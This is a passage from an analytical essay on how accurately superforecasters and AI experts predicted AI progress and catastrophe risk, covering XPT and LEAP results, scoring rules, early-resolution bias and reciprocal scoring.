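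A well-calibrated forecaster can still give a low probability to what happens. When a question asks for a number, forecasters have to spread their probability over many possible answers. Someone who divides it equally among ten ranges gives 10% to whichever range turns out to be right, and is perfectly calibrated if the answer falls in each range a tenth of the time. The superforecasters' 9.3% for the MATH result is therefore weaker evidence against them than 9.3% for a yes-or-no event that happened would be.

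This explains less of the Olympiad result, because forecasters in 2022 were asked when AI would win gold, and 2025 was near the early end of the possible answers.

The width of the ranges matters less when comparing the two groups, because both answered the same questions. If the four outcomes were independent, the probability each group gave to all of them together is the product of the separate probabilities:

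Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020

Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031

The first is about 65 times the second, so someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the more accurate view of AI progress should now be more than 98% confident that the experts had it.

But the outcomes weren't independent, since the same improvements in AI raised all the scores. At the other extreme, suppose that everything depended on how fast AI advanced, and that any speed high enough to produce Olympiad gold by 2025 would also have produced the other three results. The probability of all four is then just the probability of the least likely one:

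8.6% ÷ 2.3% ≈ 3.7

The record now favors the experts by only about 4 to 1, and the same person should be about 79% confident in them. If the four questions provided as much evidence as two independent ones, the ratio would be about 8 to 1. The true ratio is probably closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1, because three of the questions were about language models' test scores and the fourth was about mathematics, which one of those tests also covered.

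Even under the assumption most favorable to the superforecasters, they gave a 2.3% chance to what happened, so they probably underestimated AI progress in 2022 rather than just being unlucky. The experts gave it 8.6%, which is a much more ordinary miss. These comparisons call for some caution because the institute's analysts singled out the four results after they were known, although the questions dated from 2022. Any conclusion also applies only to AI progress, since the institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their forecasts of catastrophe.

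### Forecasts made since 2025

LEAP began collecting forecasts in 2025, after three more years of rapid progress, but many of its panelists' forecasts were still too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of them with the results in October 2026. The table below combines his comparisons, from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute.

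| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, who was higher than most panelists: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
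| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at an annual rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

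The programming result was less dramatic than it looks because the benchmark had only 15 hard problems at the time, as a reader of the institute's report pointed out. The top four models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, so the best score rose from 7% to 33% while the number of problems that any model could solve rose from three to five. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two problems. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, though, so the forecast was probably far too low even allowing for the small number of problems.

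Todd gives two reasons for these errors, based on forecasts that Todd also got wrong. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether this would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued. This was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, and it would have looked good if progress had slowed.

The other reason was a mistake about how benchmark scores grow. When AI improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the score to go from 10% to 12%, because it last rose by two points, will badly underestimate the next result. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts after that.

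Nearly all of these measures rose because AI improved faster than expected, so they aren't five independent tests. They show that most forecasters misjudged one trend, but that trend matters to many other forecasts about AI, so the mistake isn't minor.

### The Millennium Prize problem

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

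The researchers could give a median date of 2054 and still think 2026 was possible. Someone who thinks the chance is the same every year, and that the total reaches 50% in 2054, gives the first 21 months about a 4% chance. For one such person, this would be a bad miss but not an impossible one. It is more worrying as a judgement on the whole profession, because these people worked on the technology.

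Being optimistic about AI in general wasn't enough to get this right. Todd expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new mathematical insight, and partly for that reason gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

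### Early results are biased towards surprises

Any score given in 2026 to AI forecasts is biased, because a forecast that something will happen by 2030 can be marked right as soon as it happens but can't be marked wrong until 2030.

Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of 100 AI milestones a 50% chance of happening by 2030, and 50 of them do happen. Suppose also that 25 of those happen by the end of 2026. Anyone who checks the settled questions at that point will find 25 successes and no failures, and will conclude that the forecasts were much too low.

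*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this effect on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts about 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events happened before their scheduled closing dates, but among forecasts with the same probabilities, including those 35 raised the share of events that happened by 1.47 percentage points.

The effect should be larger for AI if a larger share of AI questions are about milestones with distant deadlines. It may explain some of the impression that everyone underestimated AI, because the people who expected too much by 2030 can't be proved wrong yet. It also affects the XPT's Olympiad question, which was settled early when AI won gold. If AI hadn't won by mid-2025, the question would still have been open and wouldn't have counted against anyone. The bias doesn't explain the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, because those questions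 were about how high AI would score, not how soon it would succeed. It also explains little about the LEAP forecasts for the end of 2026, since few of those questions had much time left when Todd checked them, and AI had beaten several of the forecasts months earlier.

### Forecasts that were close, or too fast

Not everyone underestimated AI. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared their median forecasts with the results:

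| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
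| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close. Just as the survey began, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. The organisers added these results to the questions a few weeks after the survey opened. Respondents who knew about them had to extrapolate much less than the table suggests. Even so, the median FrontierMath forecast was less than a point from the result, while many LEAP panelists, forecasting later in the same year, expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than AI had reached by the end of 2025.

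The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because its starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Using up-to-date figures, Epoch AI calculates that the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the start. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected starting figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

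The respondents had more in common with the concerned group of 2023 than with the typical superforecaster. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their results alone don't show that people with these views are better at forecasting AI.

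The survey gives a reason to doubt this. People who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly higher than people who expected them by 2030, though the difference could have been chance. A forecaster can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will replace human workers, so people who forecast benchmarks well can still disagree widely about when that will happen.

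Respondents also had mixed results on risk. They forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models, giving a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is:

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

Someone who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the largest error is informative. Many respondents doubted that AI could create truly new threats, and they seem to have been right. But they didn't expect AI to give useful help to people with only basic training, and such help was also enough for the higher rating.

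Other forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. The best-known is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Todd reports that progress since its publication in 2025 has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, so changes it predicted would take a year have taken roughly 13 to 17 months. That error is small compared with those of most forecasters. The scenario described the course of events its authors considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Yet even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

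Leaders of AI companies also tended to be too optimistic, but by less than their critics expected. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high, too.

Most forecasters were too cautious about what AI could do and how much people would pay for it, but they were right that it would have little visible effect on national output or employment by 2026.

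### From AI capabilities to politics

People with good records on AI may have the reverse of the superforecasters' problem, in that their skill may not carry over to other subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that they earned their reputations when the main question was how capable AI would become, and that they did well by taking straight-line trends seriously even when the implications sounded like science fiction. Nardo thinks that politics, international relations, the economy and culture will now do more to determine how AI turns out, and that the same forecasters are much worse at predicting those.

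Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text-prediction programs would become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves while solving a problem, and then agents that work in groups. The essay was also about right on how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use. But Kokotajlo also expected a surge of AI propaganda, which turned out smaller than feared, and expected the internet to split into separate ideological versions, which didn't happen. *AI 2027* had a similar weakness. In its scenario, China brings its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

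Both works share an author, so this is a small sample. The AI Digest survey partly fits the pattern, since respondents were close on most benchmarks but expected three times as much public concern about technology as there was. The economic forecasts fit less well. They were right about output and employment but badly wrong about revenue, so it isn't true that forecasters predict technical progress well and everything else poorly.

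Nardo also notes that the forecasts have become much vaguer, and takes this as a warning sign that AI has become harder to forecast. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 essay alone over a weekend, and it described one specific future five years away. *AI 2027* took a team months and looks only two years ahead, yet it gives wide ranges of dates and different outcomes depending on whether AI companies agree to slow down. The vagueness could equally mean that the forecasters have become more honest about their uncertainty. That would make them better calibrated if their wide ranges contain the right answer where a precise prediction would have missed.

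Nardo's argument matters most for the dispute about whether society would respond to dangerous AI in time. Extrapolating trends can't show how the public will react to a serious accident, or whether the United States and China will negotiate. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument were more optimistic than he was, mainly about what would happen after dangerous systems were deployed, which depends heavily on such reactions. They have a longer record of forecasting politics than most AI specialists, which is a reason to take their optimism seriously. But none of the questions they were scored on involved governments trying to control something more capable than themselves.

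## Does accuracy so far show who is right about the risk?

The XPT's organisers hoped questions with early answers would help settle the dispute about 2100. If the participants who were most accurate on those questions tended to share a view of the long-run risks, that view would deserve extra weight. By mid-2025 the organisers could check, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports no such tendency. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

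The institute also sorted participants into four equal groups, from least to most accurate, and compared the groups' median forecasts of risk by 2100. Because each group had only about 40 people, the analysts estimated a margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples from each group's members and measuring how much the median varied. More accurate groups didn't consistently give higher or lower forecasts of risk, so neither skeptics nor concerned forecasters can use the XPT to argue that better forecasters tend to agree with them.

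### Why the correlation might be close to zero

The XPT could have produced this result whether or not skill at short-range forecasting helps people judge the risk of a catastrophe, though the simplest explanation is that it doesn't.

Only 38 questions had answers, out of 172 by the institute's count, which presumably treats each date in the tournament's 59 questions separately. A score from 38 questions contains a lot of luck, and luck hides real correlations:

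observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill)

The XPT is better evidence against a strong correlation between skill and concern about AI than against a moderate one. Suppose skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores. A true correlation of 0.3 would then show up as about 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. With 169 participants, that is right at the threshold for statistical significance, so researchers would miss it about half the time. They would almost certainly have noticed a true correlation of 0.7.

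The range of skill was also narrow, because everyone in the tournament was a superforecaster or an expert. Adding the members of the public, who typically scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, would widen it. But the public's forecasts of extinction changed by a factor of about a million depending on how the question was worded, so they wouldn't show much about what less skilled forecasters believe.

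The 38 questions also had little to do with what the two sides disagree about. They covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks, none of which tests whether people could control a very capable AI. Combining these subjects may have hidden a relationship between concern about AI and accuracy on the AI questions. Someone who expected all technology to advance quickly would have gained points on the AI questions and lost them on the climate questions. If such people also worry more about AI, those gains and losses could cancel out, leaving no correlation between concern and overall accuracy.

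### How much the outcome would show

Waiting until 2100 would help less than it might seem. A likelihood ratio compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what actually happened. For the final medians of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, the ratios are:

No catastrophe: 99.88% ÷ 80% ≈ 1.25 in favor of the skeptics

Catastrophe: 20% ÷ 0.12% ≈ 167 in favor of the concerned group

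Someone who starts out thinking the two forecasts are equally likely to be right should be only 56% confident in the skeptics' forecast if a century passes without a catastrophe, but more than 99% confident in the concerned group's forecast if a catastrophe happens.

It would take about 14 independent cases without a catastrophe to produce evidence of 20 to 1 against the higher forecast, because each case multiplies the odds in the skeptics' favor by only 1.25. A single catastrophe would cancel out about 23 safe cases. We can't observe 14 independent centuries, and the few years since the forecasts provide almost no evidence. If the concerned group had spread its 20% evenly over the years to 2100, the absence of a catastrophe between spring 2023 and late 2026 would favor the skeptics by about 1.01 to 1. The true ratio is probably even closer to 1, because the concerned participants mostly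 feared AI far more powerful than the systems of 2023.

The scores show the same imbalance. The logarithmic score below is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better in every row:

| Score | Forecast | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.12% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| Brier | 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Logarithmic | 0.12% | 0.001 | 6.73 |
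| Logarithmic | 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 |

The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster should expect to do better, even when both rules are proper. The 20% forecast has the better expected Brier score only if the true chance of catastrophe is above about 10%, and the better expected logarithmic score only if it is above about 4%. If the true chance were 6%, the skeptic would have the better expected Brier score, but the concerned forecaster would have the better expected logarithmic score.

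Nuclear war provides a real example. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that 34 people had made in 1997. Eleven of them specialised in nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. On average, these specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years and an 11% chance within 25 years. The other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. The researchers then calculated what the scores would have been if someone had:

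| What happened | Specialists, Brier | Others, Brier | Specialists, logarithmic | Others, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war (the real outcome) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |

If one war had occurred, the ranking of forecasters would have reversed. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this follows logically whenever the top forecasters gave a risk a lower probability than everyone else did. They recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes because it penalizes forecasters much more for nearly ruling out something that happens.

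They also note that nobody can tell whether the true risk of nuclear war in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so the world could have faced that risk and avoided war with only moderate luck.

### Only survivors keep score

Some people could survive an existential catastrophe as the 2023 project defined it and in principle check the forecasts, but nobody could do so after extinction. People can therefore score extinction forecasts only if humanity survives, so the long list of failed predictions of human extinction would look the same whether or not the probabilities behind them were reasonable.

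This also breaks the incentive for honesty that proper scoring rules create. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 20% would normally get the best expected score by saying 20%. But if forecasts are scored only when people survive, saying 0% always gets the best score. Reputation creates a similar incentive, because a forecaster who dismisses extinction can never suffer professionally for being wrong.

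It is less clear whether survivors should count their own survival as evidence at all. Imagine 1,000 planets that each face a 20% risk of extinction and 1,000 that each face a 0.12% risk. About 800 of the first kind and 999 of the second will still have inhabitants. A visitor who picks a planet at random and finds people there has evidence of about 1.25 to 1 that its risk was low. But the inhabitants could only have found themselves alive, so on one view their survival is no evidence about which kind of planet they live on.

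For a single century, this dispute hardly matters, because 1.25 to 1 is close to no evidence. It matters more for the skeptics' starting point, which is that humanity has survived for at least 2,000 centuries. If survivors can't use their survival as evidence, that record is a much less reliable guide to the background risk than the usual calculation suggests.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a subject with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". In the dispute about AI, people most readily use the speed of AI progress as a proxy.

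### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to the AI progress that occurred between 2022 and 2025. Many people infer from this that superforecasters also underestimate the danger from AI. That inference assumes that whatever made their forecasts of progress too low also makes their forecasts of risk too low.

Some evidence supports the premise. Many XPT superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, a suspicion that would lower both kinds of forecast. Superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk rose severalfold when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and LEAP's experts gave a much higher chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid. Anyone who forecast a low risk because they doubted that AGI would arrive should therefore have raised their forecast by now.

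Superforecasters expected too much progress on the climate questions, so those results don't support some people's broader conclusion that superforecasters habitually predict too little change. They seem to have underestimated progress more specifically in AI, but that is still a problem for forecasts of AI risk.

Correcting that mistake wouldn't bring the groups into agreement. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was still only about 1%, compared with 6% for the AI experts. The 2023 skeptics had even less to correct, because they already thought AI would very probably outperform people at most mental work by 2100. They mainly doubted that powerful AI would kill everyone, whereas the faster progress was a surprise about when it would arrive.

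Later evidence also weakens the premise. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than its experts did, but they were more likely than the experts to think AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years. They had apparently become more impressed by AI without becoming gloomier than the experts. However, this doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was, because someone can expect AI to be beneficial overall and still see a small chance of disaster.

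Faster progress can also bring a faster response, and some concerned participants lowered their forecasts in 2023 for that reason. A faster response probably offsets only part of the added danger, since even LEAP's optimists agreed that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the premise. On a cautious reading, the XPT's AI results should make someone about 79% confident that the experts had the more accurate view of progress. Suppose that whichever group is right about progress has a 60% chance of also being closer to the truth about risk. Confidence in the experts' view of risk should then be:

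0.79 × 0.60 + 0.21 × 0.40 ≈ 56%

If the 60% were 90%, the answer would be 73%. The benchmark results are a reason to take the higher forecasts more seriously, but they are strong evidence about risk only for someone who already thinks the two questions are closely connected.

### How accuracy changes over longer periods

Even forecasters who were clearly the most accurate on questions about 2025 might have no advantage on questions about 2100, and there is little evidence about how far ahead forecasting skill extends. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found very little public data on forecasts more than a year ahead, and even less on forecasts more than ten years ahead.

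In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that it was hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises, because many forecasts were too vague to check and few came with a stated degree of confidence. One example listed by Open Philanthropy, which published the study, is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast was precise and fairly close, but it gave no probability or range, so it can't show whether the forecasters were calibrated.

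Users of forecasting websites choose which questions to ask. The blogger niplav analysed Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook, and found that people were generally less accurate when they forecast long before a question closed. Yet questions that stayed open longer got more accurate forecasts overall, probably because people ask easier questions about the distant future, such as whether something very unusual will happen. Comparing long and short questions without allowing for this could make people seem better at forecasting the distant future than the near future.

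Tetlock and colleagues had a better test, because they asked the same people about the same countries over several periods. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. These were the average Brier scores, beside those of a simple rule that always gives the frequency with which such events turned out to happen:

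| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: simple rule | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists were still more accurate than other forecasters 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the cases in which a country declared itself a nuclear power within that time, and 9% to the rest. The others gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, and errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts decades ahead on some subjects in world politics but not on others.

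Most of the nuclear specialists' advantage came from resolution, meaning they were better at telling which countries would go nuclear. Both groups were well calibrated, but calibration doesn't require foresight, because anyone who always gives the base rate is calibrated.

The researchers also extended their curves beyond 25 years. They projected that forecasts about borders would be no better than always saying 50% after just over 50 years, while the nuclear specialists would still beat that standard after 100. But that standard is low for rare events. If events happen 12% of the time, always saying 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, while always saying 12% gets about 0.11.

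The study was small, and its forecasters could only choose probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to say 0%. The researchers also asked about things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. AI changes quickly, so forecasts about it may become inaccurate much sooner.

The result most relevant to the dispute about AI concerns nuclear war. The specialists' forecasts were well below the others' for the first 25 years, but almost the same after that. The specialists gave a 29% chance of nuclear war within 50 years and 40% within 100, while the others gave 30% and 42%. Knowing who had been more accurate so far therefore didn't help in choosing a long-range forecast. The XPT's near-zero correlations are similar, except that its participants disagreed widely about the long run and accuracy didn't predict which side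 they took.

### What the 2030 questions could add

Many more XPT questions will have answers in 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1; if not, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

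Those medians don't show how much the experts disagreed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of answers to the Bostrom question shrank by 42% among superforecasters during the tournament but roughly tripled among experts. If the question resolved yes, the result would therefore support some experts' forecasts much more than others'. It would also depend on one philosopher's idea of AGI, and it would show only that AGI had arrived early, not that it was dangerous.

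Other questions cover when the first publicly known advanced AI will appear, how much the United States will spend on computer research and development, what share of its economy will come from software and information services, and how many people in wealthy countries will be working or looking for work. The answers will show AI's economic effects more directly than benchmarks do. They are relevant to one of the disputes from 2023, when the concerned participants thought explosive economic growth before 2070 was far more likely than the skeptics did.

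Some questions about disasters will provide much less evidence. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so no result can favor either group by much. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and the median AI expert put it at 0.35%. If none happens, the likelihood ratio will favor the superforecasters by about 1.003 to 1.

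The institute also plans to use the 2030 results to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-run risks. That would be a better test than the 2025 test, but eight years is only about a tenth of the time from the XPT to 2100.

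## Can forecasts of a catastrophe be judged before it happens?

Even the questions that resolve in 2030 will leave most of the dispute open, and governments will have to make decisions about AI long before 2100. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence they can collect now. They have rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, checked whether each person's forecasts are consistent with one another, and asked AI systems for forecasts.

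### Rewarding people for predicting each other

It takes roughly 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, and the Good Judgment Project needed nine months to build up good enough records. Nobody can build such a record from forecasts for 2100, because the outcomes aren't known yet. Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the outcome, so participants can get feedback within days.

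*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure in which organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on an easy answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and all three expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, Bob and Charlie can win only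 by doing it too.

That last expectation is a common prior, the assumption most likely to be false in the dispute about AI. The paper's mathematical model shows why this matters. Each forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, so their best report is a weighted average:

report = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π)

In the model, a forecaster's own belief equals the average they expect from the others, because everyone has an unbiased clue about the same truth and no reason to expect the others' clues to differ from their own in a particular direction. But a concerned forecaster who believes 20% and expects the others to average 1% would report 10.5% if the two were weighted equally. The reward would then hide part of the disagreement without giving anyone a reason to change their mind.

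People also have a reason to ignore anything the other team won't know. The researchers suggest using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help less with an AI researcher's feel for how models behave in training, which nobody can pick up in an afternoon of searching.

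### What the experiments found

In June 2021 the researchers asked 1,284 members of the public and 17 superforecasters to forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned the members of the public to three groups. One group competed for prizes by getting close to the outcomes, one by getting close to the superforecasters' answers, and one knew that nobody would score its forecasts.

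| Group | People | Error in central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

(These are medians, in standard deviations from the unscored group's average error, so a more negative number is better. The last column covers five forecasts per question, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.)

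Rewarding people for matching superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for being right, though the full ranges they gave were slightly worse. But superforecasters were more accurate than everyone else on these questions. If the panel people are trying to match is wrong, reciprocal scoring rewards them for making the same mistake.

In a second study, conducted in the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 without a new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the country had almost 317,000 by the end of September.

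The 2020 result was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, so they didn't miss badly. Still, the teams' close agreement on the policies didn't show that they had the level of deaths right. The teams hadn't spoken to each other, but they had the same epidemiological models and news stories to draw on. When Karger and colleagues surveyed the forecasters afterwards, 7 of the 19 who completed the survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

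### Did the XPT reward judgement or knowledge of the consensus?

The XPT used a different version of reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Only the predictions about others were rewarded, so participants had no reason to shade their own forecasts, but they also had no direct reward for making them accurate. The scores are evidence about risk only if people who predict others well also judge risk well.

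The people with the best scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all of them. The top-scoring experts were also much less worried than other experts:

| Median forecast for AI | All experts | Top-scoring fifth of experts | All superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0003% | 0.0001% |
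| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| More than 10% of humans die, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 2.13% |

Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, but this supports the skeptics less than it first appears to. Superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Better general judgement should have helped with both, whereas belonging to a small community that often discusses forecasts would help only with predicting superforecasters.

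The result for experts could also come from a common habit, which is to assume that other people think somewhat like oneself. Suppose three experts each guess a group's median by taking the geometric mean of the true median and their own forecast:

| Expert's own forecast of extinction by 2100 | Guess for superforecasters (true median 0.38%) | Guess for experts (true median 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.44% | 1.2% |
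| 3% | 1.1% | 3% |
| 30% | 3.4% | 9.5% |

The expert at 30% guesses about nine times too high for the superforecasters and three times too high for the experts. The other two are never off by more than a factor of three. The most worried expert therefore gets the worst score whatever the real risk is, and the best scores go to people whose views lie near or between the two medians. The XPT's top-scoring experts were in that range on all three questions above, but this doesn't explain the top-scoring superforecasters, who were below both medians.

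Less than five months after proposing the method, Karger and colleagues recommended trusting scores for predicting other people's forecasts only if they reduced noise or bias, or helped predict real outcomes. The XPT's organisers had some evidence that people who scored well were also more accurate on short-range questions. These people tended to give low estimates of risk. But when outcomes for 38 questions were known, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about long-run risk. The most likely explanation is that low estimates went with knowing the consensus, although a modest link with accuracy could have gone undetected with so few questions.

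### Do a person's forecasts fit together?

Some forecasting mistakes can be identified without knowing the outcome or comparing forecasters. The chance that something happens by 2030 can't be higher than the chance that it happens by 2050, yet one XPT participant recalled a teammate whose forecasts broke this rule. People make logical errors on more familiar questions too. In the 2021 experiment on oil prices and the weather, the researchers excluded 72 of the 1,479 people who completed the survey, about 5%, mostly for giving logically impossible ranges on at least two questions.

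A more demanding check compares conditional and unconditional forecasts. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2070 a probability A, the forecasts of extinction have to satisfy:

risk = A × risk with AGI by 2070 + (1 − A) × risk without it

In the XPT's follow-up survey, the superforecasters' medians were 13% for AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, 1% for extinction by 2100. Multiplying these gives 0.13%. Their earlier median for AI-caused extinction was 0.225%, so the remaining 0.095 percentage points must come from futures without AGI by 2070. The risk in those futures would have to be about 0.11%, which is reasonable because AGI could still arrive between 2070 and 2100.

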